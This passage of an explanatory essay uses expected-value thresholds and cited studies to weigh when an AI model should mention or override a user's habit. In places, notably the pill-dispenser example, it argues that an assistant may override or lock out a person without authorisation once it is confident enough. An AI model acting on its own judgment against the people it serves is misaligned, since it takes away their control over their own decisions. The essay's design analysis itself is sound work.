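The override needs more confidence because a wrongful override wastes more time, not simply because it is more forceful. If the accountant could reverse it in 5 minutes, the threshold would be 5/45, or about 11%, which is lower than for the mention. The threshold also changes with the circumstances. Horvitz points out that an unwanted interruption is more disruptive when somebody is deep in another task, and that a failure to help does more harm when they are in a hurry. If the accountant is concentrating and a pointless mention would waste 20 minutes of her time, the assistant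 should wait until it is 40% sure.

These thresholds compare each action with doing nothing. An assistant that could override can usually speak up instead, so it should compare overriding, speaking up and doing nothing.

| Probability that the habit is a mistake | Minutes gained by a mention | Minutes gained by an override |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −6 | −104 |
| 25% | 0 | −80 |
| 50% | 10 | −40 |
| 75% | 20 | 0 |
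| 92% | 27 | 27 |
| 100% | 30 | 40 |

When the helper is 75% sure, overriding is no better than doing nothing, while speaking up gains 20 minutes. Overriding is the best choice only above about 92%. When Horvitz added the option of asking the user, he also found one threshold for asking and a higher one for acting without asking.

Conly's argument for force also fits this calculation. Suppose the accountant would take up a suggestion only a quarter of the time. Mentioning the habit then gains 10 minutes on average if the habit is a mistake, and overriding becomes the best choice once the helper is about 79% sure that it is. The less likely advice is to be followed, the less sure the helper must be before overriding, but it must still be at least 75% sure unless a mistaken override did less harm or a correct one did more good.

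### When the probability is wrong

The rule depends on an accurate probability, and it is hard to tell a mistake from a preference or from a choice based on knowledge the assistant lacks. An assistant that reports 95% confidence when it is right only 70% of the time would override the accountant and lose her 8 minutes on average, whereas mentioning the issue would have saved her 18.

Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tested a modern version of the threshold on recordings of people coding, writing and doing everyday tasks. It uses two probabilities, that the person needs help and that they would accept it. The assistant speaks if

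chance of acceptance ≥ F / (F + n × M)

where F is the cost of a false alarm, M is the cost of missing a chance to help, and n is the probability that the person needs help. If F is 10 and M is 30, the assistant needs a 25% chance of acceptance when the need is certain, 40% when it is a coin toss, and 77% when the need is only 10% likely.

Without such a rule, several language models offered help far too readily. About half of the suggestions from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two 2024 models, were unwanted. A small model that Fu and colleagues trained to estimate the two probabilities reduced this share to 23%. A panel of three language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet themselves, judged by majority vote which suggestions people would have wanted. The panel agreed with human volunteers 89% of the time, but nobody tested the suggestions by interrupting a real person.

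The more useful finding for designers came from a version without this training, whose probabilities were unreliable. It did best with a fixed rule of speaking whenever it estimated a more than 50% chance that help was wanted, which caught 92% of the moments when it was. A threshold calculated only from how bad each kind of mistake would be caught 39% and produced more false alarms. A simple rule can therefore beat a calculated threshold until somebody has checked that people want help about three times in four when the helper estimates a 75% chance.

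### Advice that people only half follow

The accountant can adopt the formula in one step, but other advice works only if people follow all of it. Suppose a planning app tells a courier to drive to the far end of the district first and work back towards the depot. The courier's habit of always going to the nearest stop scores 60 on some measure of a good morning, and the plan scores 100 if the courier completes it. A courier who drives out and then returns to the old habit zigzags across the district and scores only 20.

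Let θ be the courier's adherence, the probability of following any given instruction. Once the courier has driven to the far end, the expected value of the morning is

20 × (1 − θ) + 100 × θ = 20 + 80θ

This is more than 60 only if θ is above 0.5. The app shouldn't recommend the plan to a courier whose adherence is lower than that, even though it is the best plan.

The example is a simple case of the model that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, use to design recommendations. They describe what people end up doing as a mixture:

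behaviour = θ × advice + (1 − θ) × habit

Mixing advice with a person's own habits can be worse than relying on either alone, because the advice may lead people into situations where their habits work badly. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give the example of a doctor who follows a recommendation to start a new treatment but has little experience of what to do next.

The courier may also ignore the first instruction and earn the usual 60 points. Allowing for that, the plan is worth 60 − 40θ + 80θ² on average. The app could instead offer a small tip, such as visiting one awkward address before the traffic builds up. The courier earns 70 points that morning if they follow the tip and 60 if they don't.

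| Adherence (θ) | Expected value of the full plan | Expected value of the small tip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55 | 62.5 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 65 |
| 0.625 | 66.25 | 66.25 |
| 0.75 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 70 |

The small tip is better advice for anyone whose adherence is below 0.625. A courier who follows a quarter of the instructions in the full plan does worse than one who ignores them all.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that advice designed for how often a person actually follows it never does worse on average than the person's habit, since the helper can always recommend the habit itself. Advice that assumes the person always follows it has no such guarantee, and the loss can be arbitrarily large in a suitably chosen example. The loss was moderate in more ordinary simulations. When the habit was never to repair a machine, assuming the advice would always be followed reduced performance by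 up to 13.34% compared with the best adjusted advice. In a simplified medical example, the reduction was up to 6.52% if the doctor's habit was to give low doses, but almost zero if the habit was to give high ones.

The assistant doesn't need to adjust its advice when one decision doesn't affect the next. For example, it can recommend the best way to set column widths, because someone who ignores the advice is no worse prepared for the next table.

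To use the model, a helper needs an estimate of θ. *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos, 2023) describes an algorithm that counts how often a person follows its advice and updates the estimate each time. If a courier has followed 6 of 10 instructions, the estimate is 0.6, and it rises to about 0.64 if the courier follows the next one. The count should include only instructions that differ from what the courier would have done anyway. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that when the helper knows only that θ is between 0.4 and 0.8, the cautious choice is to plan for 0.4, which here means offering the small tip.

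A single number is a simplification, because a courier who has already driven across the district may be much more willing to finish the plan than they were to start it. In this example, whether the plan is good advice depends on the chance that the courier finishes it. The app could try to raise that chance by explaining the whole route before the courier sets off.

People may also follow advice partway. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension investments, participants' final portfolios reflected about 28% to 40% of the difference between AI recommendations.

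This creates a temptation to exaggerate. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) applies similar reasoning to systems that advise people on driving, heating and irrigation, and judges a recommendation by the response it produces. Suppose a household always sets its heating one degree above the advice. A system that wants the house at 20 degrees could recommend 19, but the household would then be acting on a figure the designers don't believe in, and would have good reason to feel tricked if it found out. Giving the courier a smaller piece of advice doesn't trick them, because the advice is true and they would benefit from following it. The heating system could instead recommend 20 and add that the house usually ends up a degree warmer than the household planned.

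### The cost of speaking too often

A pointless suggestion wastes a little time and makes the person more likely to ignore the next one. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, model this effect. In their model, a person's attention is the probability that they follow a piece of the AI's advice. Each time the advice is redundant, because they would have got the answer right anyway, their attention falls by 30%. When the advice saves them from an error, their attention regains 30% of what it has lost. Five redundant suggestions in a row reduce attention from 100% to 17%.

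This raises the threshold for the accountant. She starts with a 75% chance of taking up a suggestion. A pointless mention lowers that chance to 52.5%, so the next useful suggestion, if it is also worth 40 minutes, saves her 21 minutes on average instead of 30. Adding those 9 lost minutes raises L from 10 to 19. A useful mention raises her chance of taking up the next suggestion to 82.5%, which raises G from 30 to 33. The threshold is now 19/52, or about 37%, and would be higher if the calculation included more than one future suggestion.

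In one of Steyvers and Mayer's simulations, the person alternated between familiar tasks, which they always got right, and unfamiliar ones, which they got right 30% of the time without help. The person made 91% of decisions correctly when the system timed its advice, 85% when it always gave advice, and 77% when it never did. In further simulations with the same settings, good timing beat constant advice by only 3 percentage points. Timing gave no advantage if the person got familiar tasks right 80% of the time or less, because advice on those tasks was then worth giving too. Steyvers and Mayer haven't yet tested the model on people, and they assume the advice is never wrong, which makes constant advice look better than it would be in practice.

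*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the helper the option to stay silent and considers two ways to limit how often it gives advice. One applies a penalty to each piece of advice, so the helper speaks only if it expects the benefit to exceed the penalty. The other lets the person set a maximum number of times the helper can give advice.

They tested the penalty for giving advice in a simulated game in which a player steers a bird past walls to collect stars. One simulated player chased stars and paid little attention to walls, while another avoided walls and neglected stars. When each piece of advice carried a penalty of 0.3 of a star, the helper learned to advise the star-chaser almost only in the parts of the game with walls, and the cautious player almost only in the parts with plenty of stars.

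In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested limits on the questions that eight language models could ask simulated customers in customer service conversations. Without a limit, the models asked an average of 2.84 questions per conversation about what the customer wanted. The researchers measured the demand on the customer's attention by counting the questions and adding extra for any that were hard to read or unnecessary.

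| Most questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Share of the total score kept | Share of the benefit from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The figures in the last column are less impressive than those in the one before it because the models earned much of their score without asking anything. Still, questions beyond the third added little. Telling the models to ask sparingly reduced the demand on people's attention by only 16%, and a rule that compared each question's estimated value with a threshold didn't reduce it at all, which is another sign that threshold rules depend on good estimates. These were questions about what customers wanted rather than suggestions about their habits, but a limit of one or two suggestions a day seems a sensible default for an assistant that has found forty things to correct.

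### How the three views change the numbers

So far, the accountant's losses have been wasted time. The three main views differ on what else to count, especially her control over her own work, her trust in the assistant and the practice she gets.

Those who want helpers to work the person's way would say that an override takes away a decision that belongs to her, even if the assistant is right about the formula. This cost arises in both cases, so it has to come out of G as well as going into L. If the cost is A, the threshold becomes

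p > (L + A) / (L + G)

With L = 120 and G = 40, an A of 20 minutes raises the threshold for an override from 75% to 87.5%. At 40 minutes it reaches 100%, and above that the assistant should never override her, however sure it is. This fits Shiffrin's complaint much better than a larger L would, because a larger L still lets the assistant take over if it is confident enough.

People who favour correction would leave A out, since the formula serves a goal the accountant already has. They still have reason to care about her trust, because without it she will ignore later advice. Those who put her ability first would count what she learns. If the habit is a mistake, they may value a mention that teaches her the formula at an extra 15 minutes, while an override deprives her of 15 minutes' worth of practice whether the habit is a mistake or not.

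The table gives one possible set of values, assuming that people who want to work her way put A at 50 minutes for an override and 5 minutes for an unrequested mention. It leaves out the effect on later attention.

| View | Certainty needed for a mention | Certainty needed for an override if the alternative is doing nothing | Certainty needed for an override if the alternative is a mention |
|---|---|---|---|
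| Work the person's way | 38% | Never justified | Never justified |
| Correct the habit | 25% | 75% | 92% |
| Build the person's ability | 18% | 84% | Never justified |

Under all three views, the helper should mention the problem when it is between 38% and 92% sure. The views differ on whether it should speak up on weaker evidence and whether an override is ever better than a mention. The exact range depends on invented numbers, but it will be wide whenever a mention is little trouble and people often act on it. If the accountant almost never acted on suggestions, the range would shrink, and the disagreement about overriding her would matter more.

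Suppose an automatic pill dispenser detects that someone is about to take two medicines that are dangerous together, and a warning hasn't worked. If preventing the harm is worth 10,000 minutes and a needless lockout wastes 120, locking the dispenser is justified once the probability that the lockout is needed exceeds about 1%. Valuing the person's control at 500 minutes raises this threshold only to 6%. Anyone who places a moderate value on control will therefore favour stepping in on fairly weak evidence when the danger is great enough.

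Some people would refuse to put a number on the right to choose, because they think no benefit is large enough to outweigh it. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a review of assistants that act without being asked, suggests a way to respect this view. It treats the user's authorisation as a limit on what the assistant may do, and compares the benefits and drawbacks only of actions within that limit. If the accountant has allowed suggestions but not changes to her files, the assistant doesn't consider an override.

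The difficult case for this position is the pill dispenser, if its owner never authorised it to lock. A defender could reply that someone who doesn't know the medicines are dangerous together hasn't chosen the danger, so a short delay to make sure they understand doesn't override a real choice. That seems right, but it would justify only the delay. If the person understands the danger and still wants both medicines, a strict believer in the right to choose would have to unlock the dispenser, but Conly would keep it locked.

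Chen and colleagues limit advice either by capping the number of suggestions or by attaching a penalty to each one. Mathematically, the cap works much like the penalty, and in their model it holds only on average. But a person can set the cap without knowing how much they value their attention, while somebody has to choose the size of the penalty. In the robot arm experiment with the two bottles, for instance, the researchers chose the penalty for disagreeing with the user. Horvitz let LookOut's users set the values or the thresholds, and Microsoft's design guidelines advise letting users customise what an AI system monitors and how it behaves.

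Few people could say how many minutes their control over a spreadsheet is worth. Zhang and colleagues avoid a similar problem by reporting the price at which the better choice changes, and the same method works here. If the assistant is 95% sure that the accountant's habit is a mistake, an override gains her 32 minutes on average and a mention gains her 28. Its designers therefore only need to know whether she would give up 4 minutes to decide for herself, and the assistant can ask her that when she sets it up.
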